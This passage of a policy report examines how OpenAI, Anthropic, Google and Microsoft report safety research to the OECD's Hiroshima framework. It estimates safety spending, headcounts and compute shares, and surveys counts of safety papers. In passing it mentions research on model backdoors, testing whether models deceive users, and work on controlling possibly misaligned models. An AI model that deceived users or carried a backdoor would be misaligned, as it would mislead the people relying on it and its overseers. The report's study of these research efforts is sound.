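In 6(c), Microsoft repeated six paragraphs from 6(a) almost word for word. The last one refers to summaries of research contributions "below", but those summaries are in 6(a). Both versions also refer to a "Measurement section earlier in this report", which the Hiroshima form doesn't have, so the text probably came from another Microsoft publication. That would fit Ema and colleagues' interviews, in which some staff said they had mainly rearranged public material.

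### How the four answers do on the seven tests

The table applies the seven tests from the previous section to what each company wrote. Anthropic's filing has no research content of its own, so its column uses the website sections that the filing cites.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic (website, July 2026) | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Links to its own papers; no grant recipients or sums | Names outside testers; no sums for safety research | A count of papers and a named fund | Names, dates, counts and sums |
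| Scale relative to means | No figure | No figure | $10 million fund, own share not given | $20 million in credits, mostly for other fields |
| Additionality | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Argues that academics might otherwise fall behind for lack of resources |
| Independence | Outside groups tested o1 | Government institutes and METR test models | Outside testers design their own methods | A government agency leads the computing programme |
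| Openness of results | Papers online | Papers and research blogs online | Papers and watermarking code online | Papers, code and benchmarks online |
| Effect on decisions | Fairness findings inform moderation | Test results can trigger stronger safeguards | Misuse research informs model evaluations | Findings shape guidance for engineers |
| Persistence | No dates for grants | Safety policy since 2023 | One dated round of awards, 2024 | Research network since 2023, new laboratory in 2024 |

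All four companies do well on openness, which is easy for them because researchers want to publish anyway. They do worst on scale and additionality. None of them compares its spending on safety research with its other spending. Microsoft at least argues for additionality, and its argument is plausible because few universities can afford the computing power its researchers use.

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic give figures for their charitable work but not for their own safety research. Google reports $120 million for AI education and training, and a $25 million call for projects that support the UN's development goals. Microsoft values its grants, discounted software and services over a year at $4.7 billion. On its website, Anthropic lists a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and an initial $150 million for a fellowship programme that places people in non-profits.

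One explanation is that a charitable programme has its own budget and press release, while safety research costs are mostly salaries and computing time that the company never counts separately. Another, which fits the filings equally well, is that companies prefer to avoid comparison.

### Smaller companies

Bogen and colleagues found that first-round reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. They list 10 pages for ABEJA, a Japanese AI company they class as medium-sized (50 to 249 employees in the OECD's scheme). Hitachi, a Japanese conglomerate many times its size, filed 18 pages, and Amazon filed 23. Hitachi surely does more than twice as much research as ABEJA, but their reports are close in length because both companies answered the same 39 questions. Page count therefore depends more on the form and the drafter than on the laboratory.

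A small firm can also give a more exact answer than a large one. In the second round, one business with fewer than ten employees reported that, for each AI tool, it checks what other software the tool has access to and what the tool could do with no person involved. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) quotes this as an example of assessing the whole system, including the data and software around the model. The answer describes a method that a customer could ask to see. OpenAI's line about "grants and fellowships" describes no such method, although OpenAI has more research to report.

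### Who promised to file, and who did

In May 2026 the OECD named 56 organisations, including Google, that had pledged to report under version 2.0. It initially asked for reports by 1 September from organisations that wanted to be in its next review. By the end of November, 21 of the 56 had filed. Another 14 organisations that were not on the list had also filed, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT.

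Six months after the pledge, most of those that made it had not filed a report, including Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini, Zalando and the French developer Mistral AI. Anyone can check whether a company has filed. The pledge had no deadline and the OECD accepts reports at any time, so these companies haven't broken a promise. But the OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, so the work can hardly explain the delay. Slow internal approval is a likelier reason, or the report may be a low priority.

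Of the 25 organisations in the first round, 16 had filed again by the end of November. Some of the other nine, such as ABEJA and Amazon, had first filed in autumn 2025, so their annual updates were not very late. SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks had first filed in April 2025 and were well overdue. Meta, which helped write the original questions, does not appear in either round.

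The mix of organisations also changed in the second round. Ten of the 35 were French, up from none in the first. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Many of the newcomers are small firms that build applications on other companies' models, and few would have a safety research programme to report. A fall in the average quality of research answers between the two rounds could therefore be due entirely to the change in who filed.

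OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have second-round reports on the OECD's list, dated 2 October 2026. These are harder to compare with the first-round reports because question 6(c) is gone and the nearest match, 28.A, is broader. OpenAI's 2025 answer to 6(a) already mentioned nearly all of the OECD's examples for 28.A in general terms, so the company could reuse that answer without adding any facts. Readers can make a more useful comparison by checking whether the reports now give recipients and amounts for grants, under any heading. OpenAI had at least one such grant to report by the second round, the $7.5 million for the Alignment Project.

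OECD staff have started to publish their analysis of the second round. Their first post, in November, covered 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Their second post was about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen described how agents fit into their risk management over a system's life, and eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent can access.

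In these three figures, the number of organisations falls as the description becomes more demanding, though the figures come from different parts of the form and don't measure a single practice. Research answers may follow the same pattern, with many ticks under item 28 and far fewer descriptions of a particular project under 28.A. The OECD can test this in its full analysis by publishing both counts.

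### Studies of the whole set

Three groups studied the first round as a whole. The OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analysed the 20 reports available by then. It found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, such as attacking their own systems to find flaws, and that larger technology firms generally had more advanced practices.

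In announcing the study, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that developers report taking such steps. The OECD's disclaimer is on its list of filings, so a journalist who reads only the press release won't see it. A company's claim can therefore reach the public as a statement by the OECD.

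The finding about large firms has the same difficulty. These firms may well manage risk better, but they also have policy departments whose job is to write such documents. An analysis of the documents can't separate the effects of better risk management from those of better writing.

The OECD has also misdescribed its own study. On its page for the current version, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD says the study analysed 25 reports, but five of them were published between October and December 2025, after the study came out. The error is harmless and easy to find by checking the publication dates. Plenty of errors in company reports would be just as easy to find if someone looked.

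Ema and colleagues at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the 19 organisations. That is a good response rate, but those who agreed were probably more interested in the framework, and people who drafted a report have little reason to call it empty. The interviews are better evidence of how companies produced their answers than of whether the answers are right. Many drafters didn't know how much detail the OECD wanted, so some of the vagueness in Section 6 probably wasn't an attempt to hide anything.

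The four answers on research also partly support the people in Tokyo who objected to ranking the reports. A ranking by specificity would put Microsoft first. Anthropic would come last because it chose to keep its information on a website. A careless reader would take the ranking as a judgment of the two companies' research. But a public score might have persuaded Anthropic to write a proper answer and OpenAI to reread its own.

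The Washington think tank Brookings published the largest study, by Bogen and colleagues, in January 2026. Alongside their survey and interviews, they read all 24 reports filed before the last week of December 2025. They found that the reports varied widely in length, relied heavily on links and gave little quantitative evidence. The four research answers clearly show the last two problems. OpenAI separates plans from existing practice better than the reports generally do in one place, 6(d), on economic and environmental risks, where it states that much of its joint research is "in preliminary stages".

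Despite these problems, Bogen and colleagues think the framework could become an important advance in international AI governance, because companies can learn from one another's practices and business customers can compare suppliers. Those uses don't need much proof, since an engineer who reads about Microsoft's benchmark, for example, can download it and see whether it works. But a government that wants to know whether the industry is doing enough safety research needs totals it can trust, which the first-round reports don't provide.

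### What close reading can establish

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk in a way that met the study's standard for substance, which is roughly one in ten of those that mentioned it. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm.

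Jaworski checked the method against 474 passages that people had labelled by hand. The models rarely missed a relevant passage, but their labels matched the human ones only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap between 41 and 4 is too wide for that to matter much. Directors can face legal consequences for misleading investors in annual reports. If most companies write in generalities even there, it is not surprising that they do the same in a voluntary form.

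One person could read all 60 documents from the two rounds of Hiroshima reports. Comparing them shows things that no single report would, such as that two companies list the same fund. Reading them in date order shows which companies stopped filing and, where the answers are written in the form itself, whether a company has added a name or a sum to a vague claim since the year before. A reader can also compare a company's answers with each other, as with the "many" that qualifies Google's 300 papers.

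However, a weak answer is poor evidence of weak research. To use invented figures, if companies with strong programmes write a weak answer 50 per cent of the time, because a busy policy team filled in the form, and companies with weak programmes do so 70 per cent of the time, the answer reveals little. A reader who initially thought strong and weak research equally likely should put the chance of weak research at 58 per cent after a weak answer, and the chance of strong research at 62.5 per cent after a detailed one. The filings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that weak answers are common even at companies with real research to describe.

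Reading alone cannot show whether a claim is true. The fellows would know how Microsoft's 13 collaborations are going, but the sentence in the filing would be the same whether all of them were producing good work or half had ended after a first meeting.

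## Money, staff and computing power

A company's written answer doesn't show how much research is behind it. One way to find out is to measure the money, staff and computing power the company devotes to research, but companies publish very little of this information. The best official figure is a Microsoft headcount from 2025, which includes policy and customer-facing staff as well as researchers.

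### What counts as research

Any total a company reports for safety research depends on what it counts as research. Governments faced this problem decades ago, when they wanted to compare research spending across countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (current edition 2015) sets out their common rules. An activity must, at least in principle, meet all five of its criteria to count as research and development (R&D).

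- The work is novel. For a company, this means aiming at findings that its industry doesn't already use.
- It is creative, so it starts from original ideas and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
- It is uncertain. Nobody can be sure at the start whether it will succeed, or how much time and money it will take.
- It is systematic, with a plan, a budget and records.
- It is transferable or reproducible, so other people could use the result or repeat the work.

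The last criterion doesn't require publication. A company can keep its findings secret and still meet it by recording them for its own staff.

The table applies the criteria to four activities that companies often describe as safety work. Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) has two rows because it can be routine or original.

| Activity | Novel | Creative | Uncertain | Systematic | Transferable or reproducible | R&D? |
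|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation: checking flagged material against written rules | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red-teaming with known attacks before a release | No | No | Slightly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red-teaming to discover a new kind of attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if recorded | Yes |
| Compliance: checking products against laws and policies | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
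| Interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if recorded | Yes |

These classifications have exceptions. Engineers who invent a way to detect a type of abuse that existing filters miss are doing R&D, even if they work in the moderation department. An interpretability team that runs an established tool on every new model is doing routine testing, which the OECD doesn't count as R&D even when research staff do it.

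Microsoft's red team does both product testing and research. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every flagship model added to one of its cloud services. Much of that was probably pre-release testing with familiar methods. But the team has also researched ways to detect hidden backdoors in models that anyone can download. Counting either the whole team or none of it as research staff would therefore be inaccurate, and a better figure needs an estimate of how the team divides its time.

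Microsoft's work on measuring risk varies in the same way. To test voice products, its staff transcribed the speech and ran the text through their existing tests, which is sensible engineering with little novelty. In the same year, a group at Microsoft Research helped develop a framework for measuring vague and disputed concepts in AI systems, using methods from the social sciences. This work would easily meet the five criteria.

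The *Frascati Manual* gives criteria for whether work is research, but readers have to judge separately whether that research is about safety. PromptWizard, Microsoft's tool for rewriting instructions, would probably meet its criteria, although the tool has little to do with harm. A company's spending figure would be much more useful if the company also published its answers to both questions.

### Money

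Company accounts normally show one total for R&D, because accounting rules require the total but let the company decide whether to break it down by purpose. Safety spending would also be awkward to report separately. A company may record an interpretability researcher's pay under R&D, a moderator's under the cost of running the service, and a compliance lawyer's under administration. Some researchers work on both safety and product quality, often in the same experiment.

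Companies could still produce a figure for safety work, since they routinely estimate how staff divide their time when they claim tax credits for research. But a company has little reason to do the same for safety if nobody requires it and the result might look small.

Anthropic's overall spending is publicly known in rough outline, but its spending on safety research is not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used press reports to estimate the company's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went on computing power for R&D and about $2.7 billion on inference, which means running finished models for customers. That leaves roughly $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries. The figures come from company projections made near the end of the year, so they should be close to the final ones. The $4.1 billion and the $2.9 billion both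 include spending on safety research, but the breakdown doesn't show how much.

The totals also go out of date quickly. R&D World, a trade publication, put Anthropic's R&D spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, about as much as the company spent on everything in 2025. The two figures may treat some costs differently, such as shares given to employees, but the growth is too large for that to explain most of it. If Anthropic's safety budget had stayed the same, it would have become a much smaller share of R&D spending.

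The most likely place to find a safety budget is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. On the cover, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways from the prospectus, including the company's cash, its computing contracts and his view that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The list doesn't include a safety budget. Mowshowitz writes about AI safety constantly and would have had good reason to mention one, so the prospectus probably doesn't contain a prominent figure.

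The sums that companies did publish in 2025 and 2026 are for individual programmes:

| Company | Date published | Sum | Why it isn't a total for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2025 | $10 million for the AI Safety Fund | Several companies paid into the fund, and Google did not report its own share |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | $20 million in computing credits | Most of the fields supported have nothing to do with safety |
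| OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project | It is one grant to outside researchers |

No yearly total for safety research appears to be public for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic in either year. Adding the three sums would not give a useful lower limit, because they mix cash with credits and cover different periods. Readers have to rely on indirect evidence for the largest cost, which is the pay and computing power of a company's own safety researchers.

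### Staff

Staff are easier to count than spending, partly because they have job titles and are named as authors on research papers. Microsoft has published its count more than once. According to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024), the group responsible for making sure its AI products are safe grew from 350 to 400 people in 2023, and more than half of the 400 worked on this full-time. The growth came partly from new hires and partly from giving existing employees a new role.

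In its Hiroshima filing of April 2025, Microsoft reported that its "Responsible AI Community" had grown by 33 per cent to over 540 employees, again with more than half of them full-time. That implies a starting point of about 406, which fits the earlier figure. The number of full-time members rose slightly faster, by 36.7 per cent. This is good evidence that Microsoft didn't only add part-time volunteers to a list, although transfers from other teams could still account for some of the growth.

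The community is much broader than a research team. Microsoft counts the people who run its governance system, from vice-presidents to "champions" in product groups, as well as responsible AI engineers, the red team and staff from Microsoft Research. It reported that the growth in full-time staff came from engineering, research, policy and customer engagement, but didn't say how many came from each. Many of the 540 must therefore do work that doesn't meet the Frascati criteria for research, such as reviewing products before release, though that work may prevent more harm than a research paper would.

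Part-time members are another difficulty. In the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD solves this by counting full-time equivalents (FTEs), so someone who spends a fifth of the year on research counts as 0.2. Suppose 270 members of Microsoft's community work on responsible AI full-time and the other 270 give it a fifth of their time. The community would then amount to 324 FTEs, or 405 if the part-timers gave half their time. Microsoft could remove this uncertainty by also reporting the FTE total.

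A comparable figure for 2026 is harder to find. Microsoft's announcement, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), gives no headcount, and neither does the web summary of its latest transparency report. The passage on the governance community in the full report, *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), describes more investment in people who build custom products for customers but gives no number.

Microsoft instead emphasises how much work the community did. Its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Staff reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses of AI in the year to June 2026, compared with 396 in 2024. They also handled nearly 2,500 other reviews of generative AI products and features. These numbers suggest that the programme hasn't shrunk much, but they don't measure how many people work on it. Microsoft also changed its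 process so that employees answer a few factual questions and software directs each case to the relevant requirements. The same number of reviewers could therefore handle more cases, or spend less time on each.

Employee counts also leave out people who work for outside organizations. Over the same year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general testing and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. A company that hires outside testers could do more safety work than one with a larger staff, although buying tests is often closer to quality control than to research.

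For the leading AI labs, the available numbers come from outsiders. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), gives what she calls a rough estimate of how the companies are staffed. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4 per cent, worked full-time on safety. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three were at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

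The total of 373 is less precise than it looks, because more than half of it is a round number for OpenAI. If OpenAI's true figure were 150 or 250, the share would be about 2.9 or 3.8 per cent. The definition of safety staff probably matters more, and Mentat notes that it is unclear what the count measures. Adding people who monitor misuse, or engineers who train models to refuse dangerous requests, might double the total. The 11,000 employees also include sales staff, accountants and lawyers. If only half of the 11,000 worked in research, the safety share of research staff would be nearly 7 per cent.

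*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations across the whole field and estimates a total of about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. Its main weakness is that it starts with a spreadsheet of known organisations, which may leave some out. When a reader pointed out some missing organisations, the author replied that they had not come up in the search and promised to add them.

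This kind of list works well for a non-profit with twelve researchers and a staff page, but badly for a large company, where the safety teams can change size in a few months and many engineers do safety work part of the time. Comparing the two estimates would suggest that the four labs employ more than half of the world's technical safety researchers. That could be true, but Olson's count came later and may include people who would count as non-technical, or not count at all, in the other estimate. The labs probably have hundreds of full-time safety staff between them, but the evidence is too weak to rank, for example, Anthropic against Google DeepMind.

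Companies could easily improve on these estimates by publishing how many full-time-equivalent staff work on safety research and which teams they counted. Outsiders could then compare that number with the authors listed on the teams' papers. A company may have security reasons for not naming every employee, but publishing a total would not expose anyone.

### Computing power

A safety team also needs computing power, or compute. To test whether a large model will deceive its users, researchers have to run it thousands of times and sometimes train altered versions of it. Without enough compute, they have to study smaller models and hope that the results also apply to larger ones.

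Compute may be a better measure of a company's priorities than cash. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, and he expects it to need more. Such a company can easily afford another hundred researchers. Giving them chips is harder, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve a customer at the same time. A large allocation of compute to safety therefore delays products, which makes it a more convincing signal than a donation.

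Computing power is also a large part of the cost. Suppose each of the 373 people in Olson's count costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, or $373 million in all. At Anthropic in 2025, R&D compute cost about 1.4 times as much as everything other than compute. At the same ratio, safety teams' compute would add more than $500 million. They may get far less than this, and a spending estimate based on headcount alone wouldn't reflect the difference.

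The size of a company's published models is a poor guide to its research compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent, or $480 million, went on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of OpenAI's spending, more than $4.5 billion, could include trial runs, abandoned models and safety experiments, but readers can't tell from these figures whether it paid for a large safety programme or almost none.

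Even a company with full access to its own records would struggle to give one correct figure for the share of its computing power used for safety, because safety and capability research often use the same training run. Late in training, a model may learn from one set of examples both to give better answers and to refuse dangerous requests, so the company can't divide the computing power for that training between safety and usefulness.

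Take an invented company that uses 1,000 units of compute for R&D in a year. Its safety teams use 30 units for their own experiments. Another 100 units go on a late stage of training in which a fifth of the examples concern safety. Three ways of counting give very different results:

- Counting only the safety teams' experiments gives 30 units, or 3 per cent.
- Adding a fifth of the late training stage gives 50 units, or 5 per cent.
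- Adding the whole stage, on the grounds that the company could not release the model safely without it, gives 130 units, or 13 per cent.

Under the Frascati criteria, the lowest figure fits best if the training method is well established, because applying a known method is part of making the product. A higher figure would fit better if the company were testing a new method. The 13 per cent figure is the hardest to defend, because the company would have needed most of that training anyway to make the model useful.

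An interpretability team may need access to a model that cost $500 million to train, but the company would have trained it without them. A reasonable rule is to count as safety compute only what the company would have saved by closing the safety programme. This excludes the original training, includes the team's own experiments, and fits the additionality test. However, a company that redesigns its main training run to make a model safer would get no credit under this rule, even though that might be its most valuable safety work of the year.

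Epoch AI cautions that a share of compute spending isn't the same as a share of the calculations performed, because training runs and research often use chips with different efficiency. If small experiments leave chips idle more often, a safety team could account for 5 per cent of the bill but a smaller share of the calculations.

There are now good outside estimates of the total computing power that leading AI developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much five of them use for R&D and for inference, including capacity they rent from other companies. But no leading developer appears to have published the share of its computing power that went to safety research in 2025 or 2026. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to one safety problem.

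Developers probably have most of the data they would need to report what share of their computing power goes to safety research. Large computing clusters use scheduling software that records which team or project ran each job, so a company could add up its safety teams' jobs fairly easily. It would still have to decide how to treat shared training runs, but it could publish a figure that leaves them out and describe them in words. Security is a weak reason to withhold the figure, because a percentage gives competitors little help in working out how the company trains its models.

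### Calculating the share

For any of the three inputs, the basic calculation is

safety share = safety research input ÷ total research input.

Both numbers should cover the same company and period and use the same unit. Dividing a five-year pledge by one year's R&D spending, for example, would make the share look about five times too large.

Microsoft's figures show how much the result can vary. The company reported about 81,000 product R&D staff in its annual report for the year to June 2024. The responsible AI figures are from a few months later, which is close enough for a rough calculation. The last column replaces the 81,000 with an invented figure of 10,000 people working on AI, since most of Microsoft's developers work on other products. The last row assumes that a quarter of the full-time members are researchers.

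| Who counts as safety research staff | Number | Share of 81,000 R&D staff | Share of 10,000 AI staff (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the responsible AI community | 540 | 0.67% | 5.4% |
| Full-time members only | 270 | 0.33% | 2.7% |
| Full-time researchers only (assumed to be a quarter) | 68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The highest result is more than sixty times the lowest, although the company and its employees are the same in every cell. Microsoft could truthfully say that one in twenty of its AI staff work on responsible AI, and a critic could reply that fewer than one in a thousand of its developers do safety research. The broadest count includes policy staff who wouldn't be among the 81,000, so the first row isn't strictly a share.

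Comparing companies is therefore risky unless they use the same definition. Comparing one company's figures over time is safer, as long as it keeps its definition fixed. Microsoft's full-time responsible AI staff grew by 36.7 per cent between its 2024 and 2025 reports. If its AI research staff grew by 20 per cent over the same period, responsible AI staff rose as a proportion of research staff, but if research staff grew by 60 per cent, that proportion fell. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the narrow or the wide definition is better.

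### What a low share means

Researchers who dislike such measures reasonably object that inputs don't measure quality. Five people with the right idea can achieve more than a hundred without one, and a company can waste any amount of compute on badly designed experiments. Publishing the share could make the problem worse if companies responded by moving product engineers into a department with "safety" in its name. The Frascati criteria would exclude some of this relabelling, but a determined company could describe almost any engineering project as uncertain and creative.

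When companies write that they invest heavily in safety, they are usually making a claim about effort, and figures for spending, staff and computing power are useful for testing it. These figures are also available sooner than results. A programme that began this year may not publish anything important until 2028, but the company already knows how many people it has hired and how much computing power they have.

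Headcounts will probably become less informative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems help build their successors. If AI does more of the research, a team of twenty people with a huge compute budget could run more experiments than two hundred people do now. The share of compute given to safety would then be a much better guide to a company's effort than the share of staff.

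A low share can also be a large sum. One per cent of Anthropic's R&D spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $97 million, nearly three times the whole Alignment Project fund. To judge whether enough research is being done on a particular danger, a reader needs the sum, because an experiment costs the same whatever else the company buys. Some research, such as theoretical work or studies of small models, doesn't need to grow with the company's spending on training.

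The share of R&D spending that goes to safety matters more than the amount for testing whether a company gives priority to safety, as recommended in the Hiroshima code. Safety research may also have to grow along with capability research if each new generation of models brings new risks, and tests on the largest models become more expensive as those models grow. Suppose a company raises its safety research budget from $100 million to $150 million while its total R&D spending goes from $4 billion to $20 billion. It can truthfully announce a 50 per cent increase, although the safety share has fallen from 2.5 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

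## Published research and tools

Papers and tools are the results of a company's safety research, and outsiders can check them more easily than measures of effort such as budgets and headcounts, because anyone can look up a paper and see where its authors work. In its Hiroshima filing, Google reported more than 300 papers on responsible AI. Several researchers have made their own counts of safety papers, but their totals differ widely, mostly because they define safety research and authorship differently.

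### How outsiders count papers

To count a company's safety papers, a researcher chooses a definition of safety research, collects papers by the company's staff, sorts them by topic and compares the result with the company's total output.

Counts of AI safety research depend most on how it is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, found no journal or standard category that defines the field, so it wrote its own very broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 per cent of all AI research, with Google among the three largest producers. ETO used a machine-learning model to find the articles and warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones.

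*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition of safety, with fairness and truthfulness in separate classes. A language model classified 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, using their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as safety papers. The yearly share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. A company that published many papers, mostly on fairness, would barely appear in this count.

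Deciding which papers belong to a company is also difficult. Suppose a summer intern at Google, who is also a university student, writes a paper with a Google supervisor and two professors. If one Google author is enough, Google gets credit for the whole paper. If only the lead author counts, the result may depend on whether the student lists Google or the university. If the four authors share the credit equally, Google gets a half or a quarter, depending on which affiliation the student lists.

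These choices make a large difference. In the conference count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them. OpenAI appears on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The figure of 42 is probably a little low, because the classifier applied a looser standard for crediting non-profits and universities with leading a paper than for crediting companies.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues studied five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, counting only one affiliation per author and giving priority to the institutions in the study. An intern from Oxford who also listed Google would therefore have counted entirely towards Google.

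Databases have gaps too. The one that Strauss and colleagues used contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected these from Anthropic's website. They did the same for OpenAI but not for Meta, so they probably underestimate Meta's output. They also found that their data left out an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's recorded total of 17,709 citations by almost three quarters.

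Keyword searches are easy to run but imprecise. Strauss and colleagues looked for medical research by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "clinician". The search would miss a paper about chatbots that give patients bad advice if its title and abstract mentioned only "doctors".

The last step, comparing safety papers with total output, is less reliable when companies publish in different ways. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) sorted 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. But a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers, and Anthropic's product teams may have started publishing more, which would lower the share without any cut in safety research.

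### What companies study and what they neglect

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) published the first detailed map of company research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers of technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They also corrected an earlier version, which had left out some papers because of an error in their code.

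The table compares their results with the conference papers, which come from the whole field. The categories match only roughly, and the periods differ.

| Topic | Three companies, 2022–24 (80 papers) | Conferences, 2019–26 (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
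| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| "Model organisms": small models built to misbehave, for study | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.4% |

The companies focused much more on dangerous capabilities than the field did, probably because they had the most capable models and needed the results before releasing them. Work on control and model organisms is scarce in both columns. That may be partly because researchers publish it in preprints, reports and blog posts, which the conference count leaves out.

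Human feedback was the companies' largest topic and is the most useful for their products. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but that it also makes chatbots more helpful. They expected companies to have little reason to study three neglected topics: model organisms, interacting systems and designs with built-in guarantees of safety.

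Strauss and colleagues listed very different neglected topics, all concerning harm from products already in use, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and chatbots that people become dependent on. About 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with such high-risk areas, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. With shared credit, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

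The two lists hardly overlap because the researchers disagree about which risks matter. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an excessive concern with existential risk for the gaps they found. Delaney and colleagues did not count research on deployed systems. A company's record can look strong in one study and poor in the other, so readers will need to decide which risks they care about before using either.

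*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) draws on about 680,000 peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022 by firms with AI patents. Of the firms that published AI research, 34.5 per cent had published some on AI's ethical, social or legal aspects. Firms covered a narrower range of these topics than universities did, with less on moral questions and the environment.

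The same study found that companies' patents rarely cited this kind of research. This is one of the few large-scale attempts to measure whether research affects products. Patent citations are an imperfect measure because research can change a product without leading to a patent, as when a company drops a feature after reading a study on discrimination.

### Google's 300 papers

In its filing, Google directs readers to the Google Research publications repository and the Google DeepMind publications archive. These hold the companies' research in general, and Google doesn't say which 300 papers it counted. An outsider would have to rebuild the list without a starting year or a definition of what counts.

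A Google blog post from February 2025, *Responsible AI*, mentions "over 300 research papers our teams have published." This is much more likely to be a running total than the output for 2024, though it is easy to misread because the passage is about the previous year's work. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a collection of more than 200 responsible AI papers that the company put together early that year. If the later figure continues the same count, Google added about 100 papers in three years, or 33 a year. This estimate is rough because both figures are minimums and the 2022 collection may have been selective.

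Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) also describes the 300 papers in two different ways. One part describes them as research on new AI capabilities, emerging risks and misuse, and another as papers on "responsible AI topics", a much wider category. The wider description fits the earlier record better. Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* (2023) gives a lot of space to fairness, representative data and the diversity of the people who rate a model's answers, and presents testing for extreme risks as one new area of work.

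Without the list, nobody can calculate what share of the 300 is about severe risks. But the 2025 report names a selection of 19 recent publications, and their titles give some idea.

| Subject, judging by title | Publications |
|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy and effects on users | 5 |
| Safety testing, content filters and removing knowledge from models | 4 |
| Supervising advanced models or understanding their inner workings | 3 |
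| Misuse and attacks | 3 |
| Quality or accuracy of AI products | 3 |
| Benefits of AI for science | 1 |

One of the three quality papers presents Imagen 3, an image generator that Google sells. The publication on science is an essay about the opportunities AI offers researchers. Neither would count as safety research under most definitions, though the Imagen paper may have a section on safety.

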